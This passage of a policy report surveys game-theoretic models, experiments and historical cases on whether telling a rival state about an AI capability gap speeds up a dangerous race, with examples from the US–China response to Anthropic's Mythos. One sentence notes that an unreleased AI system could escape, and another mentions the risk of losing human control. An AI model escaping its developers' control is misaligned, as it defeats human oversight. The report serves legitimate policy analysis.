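| Both capabilities | the winner's safety is gap ÷ *e* | 42% |

Teams that know nothing can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would win them the race or only add danger when they would have won anyway. In this case, they choose complete safety.

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak. Disaster is therefore likely only when both teams are weak, because otherwise the stronger and more careful team wins.

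When both capabilities are known, the danger comes from close races, however strong the teams are. With *e* = 1, the follower thinks losing is as bad as a disaster, so it would give up all its precautions to win, which would make its score equal its capability. The leader has to match that score, so its safety level can't exceed the gap between the two capabilities. If the gap is 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster.

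Armstrong and colleagues' model, which people often cite as a reason for secrecy, has an exception when enmity is low and capability varies little. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 0.5, the risk is 50% if teams know no one's capability, 78% if they know only their own, and 67% if they know everyone's. Teams that already know their own capability would therefore be safer if they learned each other's.

When two states each know only their own capabilities, a warning tells the recipient about the sender's capabilities, but the sender may still be guessing about the recipient's. This matters in a close race because the leader cuts its precautions only if it knows that the follower is close. The leader can partly learn this by testing the follower's released models.

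Bova and colleagues used the same model to study firms that promise to donate part of any enormous profits from AI. The promise makes losing less painful, so it works like a reduction in enmity. If firms with an enmity of 1 pledge half the prize to causes they consider 20% as bad as a disaster, their effective enmity falls to 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.56, and a leader with a gap of 0.2 raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.36. Firms would rarely want to withdraw such a promise after learning each other's capabilities. This suggests that an agreement to share the gains from AI could make revealing a small gap less dangerous, though rival governments may find it harder to share military power than firms do to share profits.

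### Luck and decisiveness

In Armstrong's model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept the same choice and payoffs but made the players two states and added luck. A state's performance is its capability minus its safety, and

chance of winning = exp(*m* × own performance) ÷ [exp(*m* × own performance) + exp(*m* × rival's performance)].

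The number *m* is the race's *decisiveness*, or how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. A state ahead by 0.2 in performance wins 50% of the time if *m* is 0, 73% if *m* is 5, and 98% if *m* is 20.

The effect of disclosure is easiest to see in an extremely decisive race, where luck plays no part. With the values from the paper's main comparison, enmity is 0.9 and capability ranges from 0 to 1.44. In this example, the leader's capability is 1.2. If each state knows only its own capability, the leader chooses a safety of 1.2 ÷ 1.9 = 0.63, whatever the rival's capability. If each state knows both capabilities, the leader chooses a safety equal to the gap between them divided by 0.9.

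| Follower's capability | Gap | Risk if each state knows only its own capability | Risk if both know the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.11 | 0.09 | 37% | 90% |
| 0.48 | 0.72 | 37% | 20% |

If complete safety takes a year to achieve, these gaps are about one month and nearly nine months. Disclosing the gap alarms a leader that had not realised how close its rival was, but reassures one that had feared its rival was closer.

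Luck makes the close race much less dangerous. Consider two equally capable states that both choose safety *s*. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by *m* ÷ 4 times that amount, and winning rather than losing is worth *e* × *s* to it. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the half of cases where it wins. The gain and the loss balance when *m* × *e* × *s* ÷ 4 = 1 ÷ 2, so

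*s* = 2 ÷ (*m* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1.

Solving the same equations for a gap of 0.72 gives the right-hand column below. Enmity is still 0.9, and both states know the gap.

| Decisiveness | Risk when the states are equal | Risk when the gap is 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 6% |
| 5 | 56% | 28% |
| Extremely high | 100% | 20% |

When *m* is 2, cutting corners helps so little that evenly matched states don't do it. The small risk in the unequal race comes from the trailing state, which is 73% likely to lose and accepts some danger to improve its odds.

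Emery-Xu and colleagues compared public with private knowledge, averaging over all possible pairs of states. With these values, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. Revealing capabilities therefore makes the world safer unless the race is highly decisive. States that know no one's capabilities, including their own, are always at least as safe as states that know only their own, but any government with working laboratories knows something about its own capabilities.

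The result depends on decisiveness, which nobody has measured for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that it is low in a new field and rises as researchers learn what works. In 1939 and 1940, scientists' estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so extra effort might have achieved nothing. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and the race had become more decisive.

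The evidence is mixed on how much a small lead in AI matters. OpenAI matched the jump in Anthropic's hacking results within the same month, which suggests that a small lead isn't very decisive. But if AI systems speed up their own development, a lead of a few months could grow until nobody can close it. The race would then become more decisive at the same time as warnings became more important.

The basic model also leaves out some of the danger from the laggard, because only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension, the loser's tests add to the risk. Each state then has less reason to be careful, since part of the benefit depends on the other side. If the loser's safety counts for a quarter of the total and enmity is 0.9, states that don't know either side's capability choose about 23% less safety, unless they were already at or near maximum safety. In their plain-language summary,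 Emery-Xu, Park and Trager warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

### When a laggard gambles

A state far behind in a decisive race does little harm, because it can't win. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a preliminary draft by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), describes a race in which a state that is behind can win by deploying a technology before it understands the risks.

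Two states each have a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, and both can see both levels. In every round, each state either waits, and may gain a level before the next round, or deploys a version of the technology. A more powerful version is more likely to win. Deploying the most powerful version a state can build is dangerous, and deploying a version one step below that is safer. A state at level 3 runs no risk. Winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, with *e* below 1.

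A laggard's reasoning is simplest if it expects to lose for certain by waiting. It then gambles if

*e* × chance that its attempt ends the race > chance that its attempt causes a disaster.

Suppose an attempt wins the race 39% of the time, causes a disaster 11% of the time and otherwise fails harmlessly. Either a win or a disaster ends the race, so the attempt ends it 50% of the time. The laggard gambles if enmity multiplied by this chance exceeds the chance of disaster. With an enmity of 0.8, the product is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, well above 0.11, so the laggard gambles. With an enmity of 0.2, the product is only 0.1, so it accepts defeat.

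If the hostile laggard catches up, it can deploy an equally powerful version that it understands better, perhaps with a 1% risk of disaster instead of 11%. A close race is then safer than an unequal one. A close race is more dangerous when the laggard is less hostile, or too weak for an early attempt to have much chance of success. Such a laggard doesn't deploy anything until it catches up, so catching up raises the shared risk.

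The states in Stafford and colleagues' model always know how far apart they are, so the model doesn't compare secrecy with openness. But the result indicates which recipients might react badly to a warning. Telling a hostile state that it is behind is most dangerous if it already has something useful to deploy. Technical hints in the warning could reduce the danger by helping such a state catch up, but they could also make a state that is hopelessly behind capable enough to gamble on deployment.

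Protective advice can also backfire in this model. With an enmity of 0.3, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage if each deployment has less than about a 17% chance of causing a disaster. Above about 20%, an equilibrium exists in which both states hold back while one is ahead. Advice that cut the danger from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, because states would start using a technology they had been avoiding. Advice on repairing mail servers wouldn't have the same effect, because it doesn't make the technology itself safer to use.

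### Firms that can answer each other

In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, the players choose a level of safety once and can't respond to what the others do. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, two firms can change their speed at any moment. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Each firm develops at a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is below 1, so a firm that races will eventually outrun it. *Pacing* in this model means advancing at speed *g*, exactly as fast as safety. Before any disaster, a firm earns profit at the rate

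exp(*α* × own capability − *β* × rival's capability),

where *α* is larger than *β*, so both firms earn more if they advance together. The danger depends on the distance *D* between the more capable firm and the safety level:

hazard = 0 if *D* ≤ 0, and *λ*₀ + *φ*(*D*) if *D* > 0.

The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur. It may jump by *λ*₀ as soon as a firm passes the safety level, and *φ* adds more as the distance grows, though never at an increasing rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm maximises

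the sum over all future times *t* of exp(−*r* × *t*) × chance of no disaster before *t* × profit at *t*,

where *r* is the rate at which it discounts the future. Because time is continuous, the sum is an integral.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the *effective hazard*. It is the constant hazard at which racing forever from the safety level would be worth as much as it is under the real, changing hazard. The cutoffs (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) and (1 − *g*)*α* separate three regions. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

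| Effective hazard | What can happen in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Both firms race, and lasting pacing is impossible |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Both firms may race, or both may pace |
| Above 1 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and endless racing by both firms is not |

When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, the extra growth from both firms racing brings enough profit to justify the danger, even for the two firms together. Above the upper cutoff, the danger is so great that a leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival will race regardless.

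In the middle region, both firms would prefer to pace but may end up racing. With an effective hazard of 0.9 and *r* = 3, two level firms each get 0.4 for every unit of initial profit if they pace forever, and only 0.345 if they race. But a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, so it is better off racing too. Whether the firms pace or race therefore depends on what each expects the other to do.

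Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, so endless racing is no longer an equilibrium at an effective hazard of 0.6. Sharing safety methods along with a warning would therefore help in this model, but similar help could backfire in Stafford's.

### The follower that races whenever it is behind

Even in the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind races until it catches up. This raises its profit, and it adds no danger because the hazard depends only on the more capable firm. If the follower moved slowly, the leader would also be less willing to wait for it.

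The leader decides whether to wait. If it is at the safety level with a lead of 0.1, it can advance at speed 0.5 while the follower advances at speed 1. The follower catches up after 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 units of time, and then both pace. If safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing, because by waiting it would give up too much growth while the danger continues.

A warning has therefore not necessarily failed if its recipient responds by racing. In this model, that racing is harmless as long as the leader waits. An American official who sees Chinese developers speed up after a warning would have to judge whether they mean to stop when they catch up, whereas the model's firms already know the outcome because they know which equilibrium they are in.

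The assumption about danger is harder to defend for hacking, because a follower with weaker safeguards can cause damage that the leader would have prevented, even if the follower's model is less capable.

### Hidden capabilities

Firms in the basic version see each other's progress at once. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's internal capability becomes visible only after a lag, when the firm deploys the model. This makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can race in secret and build up a lead before its rival responds:

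lead when the rival finds out = lag × (1 − *g*).

The rival will race in return, but the cheating firm keeps its lead and the extra profit. Pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough that the threat of the rival racing outweighs the gain from cheating. The longest lag that pacing can survive depends on the hazard. With the same values as before and a constant hazard above the safety level, the equations give the limits below. One unit of time is the time a racing firm takes to add one unit of capability.

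| Hazard | Longest lag at which firms can keep pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | None, since pacing fails at any lag |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.75 | 0.27 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1 or more | Any lag |

Warnings could shorten the lag between governments, just as Fudenberg and Koh hope evaluators such as METR will shorten it between firms. If Washington and Beijing immediately reported every capability threshold they crossed, neither could gain much of a lead in secret. The threat of racing, which makes a single warning look risky, would deter cheating under this arrangement.

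This version simplifies by assuming that an AI system earns nothing and endangers nobody until its developer deploys it. Real developers use unreleased systems to speed up their own research, so secrecy is more rewarding than this version implies. An unreleased system can also escape or be stolen, so a pause in releases alone would not remove the danger.

More openness does not always help. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each decide when to permanently stop development. Only advancing the frontier is dangerous, so once both have stopped, they can safely keep earning from what they have built. A firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. If the delay is long, endless racing can become self-enforcing because neither firm expects its rival to notice a stop and respond in time, and disaster is then certain eventually.

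If firms can quickly learn that a rival has stopped, each is tempted to wait for the other to stop first. How much damage this does depends on trust, meaning how strongly each firm believes that its rival is rational and not a type that never stops. At low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, firms may stop immediately or race to disaster. At high trust, two rational firms almost never race forever.

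In that intermediate range, somewhat faster news can make things worse. Each firm loses less by waiting for proof that its rival has stopped, so neither wants to stop first. Immediate stopping becomes an equilibrium again only when the news travels faster still. Two governments with a little trust that wanted to coordinate a halt could therefore do worse with a moderately good channel than with a poor one.

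### Laboratories that publish everything

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how much faster competing laboratories develop AI than they would under a common rule. The players are laboratories in one country. Each chooses what share of its computing power to use for making models more capable, and keeps that share until AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Reaching that point earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of all the laboratories.

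A laboratory's expected payoff is

chance that no catastrophe occurs × discount for the time taken × (value of the business + prize × chance of winning it).

When three laboratories race, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed creates. Gan measures the pressure to race by the reduction in danger a laboratory demands in return for a month's delay, where "danger" is the hazard added up over the whole period. Under a common rule, the laboratories would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25 percentage points. When they compete, each demands 8.3 points: 0.25 because it prefers earlier profits, 0.5 because it ignores the danger to the others, and 7.5 because it wants the prize. In the main scenario, three racing laboratories finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

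The laboratories would also slow to this coordinated pace if each immediately published all its findings about capability. Nobody could get ahead, so there would be no prize for speed. Each laboratory's research would make everyone's models more capable, so each would bear all the danger its research added.

Gan names three reasons why real publication would fall short of this ideal. A laboratory that publishes late keeps a head start until it publishes. It may also keep some research private, which brings back a reason to race. Finally, foreign rivals can read what it publishes, an effect the model leaves out. This third reason is the most serious for a question about rival states.

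A warning also differs from full publication, which removes the gap by giving everyone the methods. A warning reveals the gap but leaves most of it in place, so the prize for arriving first remains. To get the benefit of full publication, the United States and China would have to share the research that export controls and laboratory secrecy are meant to protect. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* covers agreements between countries separately.

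Outside audits and publication have different effects. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and independent audits. The accord does not limit how fast they develop AI or require them to publish the audit results. Gan calculates that it would not slow the race, because each laboratory would still gain as much from speeding up.

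The numbers depend heavily on the scenario. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race as fast as in that example. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, a common rule reduces it to 3.8%. If racing laboratories would finish in less than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed race. These assumptions matter more for the 69-month figure than for the explanation of why publication slows the laboratories.

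### Why the models disagree

| Model | Players | What they choose | What happens when players can see more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Development teams | Safety, once | Risk usually rises, but can fall when enmity is low |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | States | Safety, once | Risk falls on average unless the race is highly decisive |
| Stafford and colleagues | States | What to deploy, round by round | Not compared, since the gap is always visible |
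| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Firms | When to stop for good | Stopping becomes easier, except in part of the range of intermediate trust |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Firms | Speed, at every moment | Pacing becomes easier to sustain |
| Gan | Laboratories in one country | Share of computing power for research, once | Full publication slows them to the coordinated pace |

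Much of the disagreement between the models comes from whether they let players respond to each other. A state that chooses only once can use news of the gap only to compete better. A state that chooses repeatedly can also use the news to check whether its rival is holding back, and punish the rival if it isn't. The United States and China will have many chances to respond to each other, which favours the models with repeated choices. But if officials believe the next AI model will settle the race, they may behave as if they had only one choice left.

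The size of the gap matters in every model that includes one, but its effect varies. A large gap makes states more cautious in a decisive race, because the laggard can't win, and less cautious in Stafford's model, because a hostile laggard can still win by deploying early. Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind at hacking in mid-2026. If complete safety would take a year, and the race were extremely decisive with an enmity of 0.9, a leader that knew the gap would run a 63% risk of disaster at four months and a 35% risk at seven. The leader in the earlier example, which knew only its own capability, ran a 37% risk. Disclosure could therefore do serious harm if the gap is four months and almost none if it is seven, though nobody knows how long complete safety would really take.

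The models also differ on who can cause a disaster. If only the leader's progress is dangerous, a follower can safely race to catch up. If a follower's hasty deployment can also harm everyone, its reaction to a warning becomes dangerous too. The most capable AI system may well be the main danger when the risk is losing human control, but a less capable system with poor safeguards can also do great harm through hacking.

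All these models assume that a disaster is at least as bad for each player as losing the race. Armstrong and colleagues mention rivals who would prefer a disaster to the other side's victory, but leave them out of their model. Officials who think that losing the race would mean losing their country might come close to that view, and they would have little reason to be careful, whatever the size of the gap.

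None of the models includes a government deciding whether to send a warning. Players see the gap, see it late, or don't see it, and whatever they see is true. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure and spying as subjects for future work. A state that received a real warning would have to judge why its rival sent it and whether the rival was exaggerating.

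## What people and governments have done on learning they were behind

Officials who have just learned that a rival is ahead may panic, misread the news or carry on as before, whereas players in a mathematical model always find their best move. Researchers have studied how volunteers and experts behave in simulated races, and a few real races left enough records to show how governments reacted.

### An experiment with paid volunteers

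Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They paired the participants, and each person played a company racing the other's to develop a technology. In every round, both players chose at the same time whether to work safely or unsafely. The table shows how many points a player earned in one round.

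| Player's choice | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, 1 step forward | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe, 1.5 steps forward | 2.4 | 2 |

From the fifth round on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so a race lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a winner who had cut corners could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race:

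chance of a setback = maximum risk × share of rounds played unsafely.

The maximum risk was 60% for one group of players and 90% for another. A winner who had worked unsafely in half the rounds therefore faced a 30% or a 45% chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, and they expected people who liked risk, as measured by a choice of gambles beforehand, to choose the unsafe option more often. But players facing 90% chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60%, and players' taste for gambles did not predict their choices.

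The scoring may explain part of the first failure. Suppose a player works unsafely in one of nine rounds against a rival who always works safely. The player wins the race by half a step, with only a 7% or 10% chance of a setback, depending on the maximum risk. The expected score is about 103 points at 7% and 99 at 10%, compared with 59 if both players stay safe. The higher maximum risk would deter a player from working unsafely in every round, but it makes little difference to one who only wants to finish slightly ahead.

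Fernández Domingos and Han later added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, which behaved differently from the other two. Most of the results suggest more unsafe play in this group, although one chart's caption states the opposite.

### The rival's last move and the size of the gap

After the predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players. The clearest was that players copied their rivals. A player who had worked safely had about 1.8 times the odds of switching to unsafe work if the rival had just worked unsafely. Falling behind had a smaller effect. After a round in which both had worked safely, each step behind raised the odds of switching by about a third.

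For example, if a player would otherwise work unsafely 60% of the time, being one step behind would raise this to 67%, while seeing the rival work unsafely would raise it to 73%.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. If position had no effect, chance would produce a result at least this strong about 5% of the time in one version of the analysis and 11% of the time in another. The pattern also disappeared among players who had just worked unsafely themselves, where those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to work unsafely again. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that they found these patterns by exploring the data, and that the analysis does not show that one round's move causes the next.

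The experiment also did not test the effect of disclosure, because every player could always see both sides' progress. Researchers could test it by showing the gap to half of the pairs and hiding it from the rest.

If states behave like these volunteers, a state that receives a warning may care more about how carefully the sender works than about how far ahead the sender is. A warning could then provoke less racing if the sender described months of testing than if it reported the same lead without mentioning safety.

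A laboratory game can show that ordinary people will cut corners to keep up, even without hostility towards the other side, but not how strongly a government would react. Governments decide slowly and through many people, and they can negotiate, inspect and spy, whereas the volunteers could only choose between two ways of working. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

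### Secrecy and theft in expert games

Gruetzemacher and colleagues ran the simulation game Intelligence Rising 43 times, with players who knew more about AI. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance, or were training to. Players could act openly or in secret.

Deception was common in the games. Players often criticised others' conduct in public while doing the same things in private. One team, playing Microsoft, signed a treaty to hold back research until safety work was finished, then continued the research in secret. Only a few games produced an agreement to slow down, and usually at least one important party broke it. The rules may have encouraged such breaches, because the organisers privately asked each party whether it wanted to comply or cheat.

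In quite a few games, when the side in second place learned that it was losing, it attacked the leader to stop it from finishing instead of trying to develop AI faster. For example, a Chinese team might learn from published research or spying that Alphabet, Google's parent company, was close to building transformative AI, and launch a cyberattack to halt the project or steal the result. A warning could give a real government the same reason to attack.

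The games also offer some support for openness. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that building up ordinary military power could be less destabilising than building up hacking power, perhaps because players could see only the first.

These findings are the recollections of three organisers, who had written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. They also did not compare games where players knew the gap with games where they didn't.

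### The Soviet Union in 1945

On 24 July 1945, eight days after the first atomic test, President Truman told Stalin at the Potsdam conference that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. This is one of the closest historical parallels to privately telling a rival that a capability threshold has been crossed, though Truman gave almost no useful details and did not say that the weapon was atomic. Stalin replied that he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against Japan.

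Stalin already knew far more than Truman told him. Soviet spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, had described the design of the plutonium bomb. A small Soviet project under Igor Kurchatov had been running since 1943, a year after Flyorov's letter. Marshal Georgy Zhukov later recalled that Stalin discussed Truman's remark that evening and talked about telling Kurchatov to hurry.

Soviet leaders had the facts about the bomb in July, but it took the destruction of Hiroshima for them to greatly expand the project. On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, Stalin put it under a committee led by Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, who could demand almost any labour or material. The historian David Holloway argues in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet leaders had not understood the bomb's political importance until Hiroshima.

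The United States disclosed much more on 12 August, when it published the Smyth Report, an official history of the bomb project. The report described several ways of producing the explosive material but left out the design of the bomb. Soviet scientists could use it to check what the spies had sent. A Russian edition also reached many engineers who had no access to secret files.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb, a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, on 29 August 1949. Nobody can say exactly how much time the disclosures saved. Uranium was scarce, and Kurchatov reportedly thought that the stocks Soviet teams had seized in Germany saved about a year. But the project became larger and less careful. Managers of the first plutonium plant exposed workers to dangerous doses of radiation and poured radioactive waste into the Techa river, where villagers got their water.

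### The United States after Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The launch showed that a Soviet rocket was powerful enough to carry a warhead to the United States. The Soviet news agency TASS had announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile in August, but the American public had paid little attention.

The launch did not completely surprise the US government either. Soviet scientists had said they planned a satellite, and American intelligence agencies had expected one. President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite itself raised his apprehensions "not one iota".

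Congress and the press were much more alarmed. Within a year the United States had created NASA and the military research agency ARPA, and passed a law to fund the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Some of the apparent acceleration had started earlier, as the Atlas missile had been a top priority since 1955. Eisenhower also resisted many demands for more weapons.

Americans then overestimated how far behind they were. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting about his missile production. By the autumn of 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet Union had only a handful of intercontinental missiles and that the United States was ahead. President Kennedy's administration still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev preferred to look strong, though an accurate account of Soviet forces might have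 calmed Washington.

The United States then disclosed the true gap in October 1961, when Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy defence secretary, said in a speech that American nuclear forces were far stronger than Soviet ones. The following year Khrushchev secretly sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba, where they could reach much of the United States, and the two countries came close to nuclear war. Historians disagree about how much he did this to narrow the gap and how much to protect Cuba from invasion. If the gap was a major reason, this was a gamble by the side that was behind, like the ones in Stafford and colleagues' model.

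### China after AlphaGo

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one. Go comes from China, and a huge Chinese audience followed the match. In May 2017 a newer version beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top player, in all three games.

Less than two months later, China's State Council published a plan for China to keep pace with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), the investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". Two professors who had advised the government told *The New York Times* that AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol had made a strong impression on Chinese politicians.

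DeepMind had described AlphaGo's methods in *Nature* before the match with Lee Sedol, so Chinese researchers knew both that the program worked and roughly how. The matches mainly showed politicians and the public what specialists already knew.

The 2017 plan had other causes too. The State Council had already named AI as a priority in 2015, and the White House published its own AI research strategy in October 2016. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving in cycles, in response to events at home as well as abroad. Besides calling for speed, the plan included targets for AI laws, ethical rules and safety assessment.

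### Washington's response to Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's announcement of its hacking model on 7 April 2026 left the US government behind an American company, even though the country was ahead of China. Officials responded by trying to see new models earlier, then hesitated because of China.

Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May asking developers to show the government new models before releasing them. Semafor's *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order* (2026) linked the order to fears about Mythos. The White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, according to Lawfare. Trump said the United States was leading China and he "didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead", as quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026). But one source told Axios that the main reason was Trump's dislike of regulation,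 so competition with China may have been partly an excuse.

Twelve days later Trump signed a new version. It asks companies to give the government access for up to 30 days before release, according to *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026). Companies may refuse. Axios had reported a period of up to 90 days for the earlier version. The new order also created a clearinghouse through which the government, technology companies and operators of power stations and hospitals can find and fix software flaws.

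The order also told officials to write classified tests of hacking ability and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explained. The United States would therefore have a formal capability threshold that its rival couldn't read. Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

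The administration did not slow down in return for this oversight. In August a White House spokeswoman said it was redoubling its efforts on innovation to widen the gap, according to *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026) ("China is increasingly worried about the AI model Mythos ahead of the Trump–Xi summit"), InternetUA's summary of a Bloomberg report.

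### Beijing's response

Chinese commentators mostly believed Anthropic. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of early reactions, found grudging respect and little open doubt. Analysts in China for the consulting firm IDC worried about Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for giving defenders early access to the model. They feared that foreign companies could use it to repair their systems, while Chinese companies would have to find the same flaws themselves and stay exposed for longer. Founder Park, a Chinese technology outlet, warned that if laboratories stopped selling their best models, followers could no longer distil them and would struggle even to learn how they worked.

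Chinese security companies and leading universities had responded by late June by developing AI agents and training specialists for defence and attack, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). In August, Semafor's *China’s AI ecosystem gears up to challenge US* (2026) said that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, was reportedly developing a rival to Mythos. ByteDance and its competitors were already trying to catch up with American models, so these reports don't show how much the announcement added to these efforts.

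The announcement also gave Chinese supporters of talks a new argument. In May the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign-policy think tank, cited Mythos as an example of why AI risk had become a global problem, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The think tank argued that only China and the United States could lead an effective response. That week the two governments agreed to reopen official talks on AI after a two-year gap.

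Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, argue that talks are easier when both governments feel at risk, because neither can then demand concessions for taking part. They think Mythos helped change American policy, and report that it worried Chinese AI risk specialists. But China had already put AI security incidents in its national emergency plan in 2025, alongside earthquakes and epidemics, so its interest in preparing predates Mythos.

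Xi Jinping called in July for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI under human control. Chinese regulators were also considering restricting foreign access to the country's best models, according to a Reuters report cited in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) adds that officials had reportedly discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) whether to let foreigners download the companies' model weights. If China closes its best models, American officials will lose one of their main ways of measuring the gap between American and Chinese AI.

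Government practice changed less than the speeches suggested. ChinaTalk pointed out that Z.ai had released GLM-5.2, and Moonshot had released Kimi K3, without any visible government scrutiny. Z.ai later delayed GLM-5.3 by two weeks, but the public record does not show whether officials asked it to.

Chinese officials also became more suspicious. By August they saw Mythos as a possible weapon and questioned why Anthropic would not let China use it for ordinary purposes, according to InternetUA. They were drafting sanctions on American AI companies, to be used only if Washington acted against Chinese ones first. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China.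 Eleven days later the Chinese and American governments announced their channel for AI incidents.

Beijing moved towards talks, tighter control and faster development at the same time. It was angry partly because it had been shut out of the repairs. A private warning with protective advice might have caused less resentment, because China learned of the danger from Anthropic's announcement but got little help.

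### Rivals that did not speed up

The best-known cases may make disclosure look more provocative than it is. People remember Sputnik because the United States reacted strongly, and rarely study announcements that a rival ignored. Most famous disclosures were also public, so leaders had to answer to frightened voters, legislators or generals. An official who receives a secret message faces less of that pressure.

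Quieter news often had less effect. Stalin did not reorganise the bomb project after years of spy reports or after Truman's remark, and Americans mostly ignored the TASS announcement. This suggests that a private warning would provoke less racing than a public demonstration, but also that it might not persuade anyone to prepare.

Some governments knew of a rival's lead or ambition and still did not commit fully to competing. In May 1961 Kennedy announced that the United States would put a person on the Moon by the end of the decade. The Soviet leadership did not approve a landing programme until August 1964, and never gave it enough money. Missile programmes had priority for the same engineers and factories.

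In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Pavel Podvig examined Soviet documents in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* (2017) and found that much of the Soviet response consisted of existing projects. Soviet experts also argued that defeating a missile shield would cost them less than building one. A government warned about an AI model that can hack might similarly decide that fixing vulnerabilities would cost less than building a rival model, though it would probably want to do both.

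The United States dropped out of the race to build a supersonic airliner. The Soviet Union flew one in December 1968, and Britain and France flew Concorde two months later. American companies were still designing theirs when Congress ended the funding in 1971 because of the plane's cost, noise and possible harm to the atmosphere. Losing threatened American prestige and sales, but not the country's survival.

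These examples show that a rival doesn't always speed up on learning it is behind, but not how often it does. To estimate that, historians would have to list disclosures, including unremarkable ones, and track what each rival did next. Private warnings would be the hardest to find, because a message that a government read and ignored leaves little trace in the archives.

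## Whether it matters if the crossing reveals a danger or an advantage

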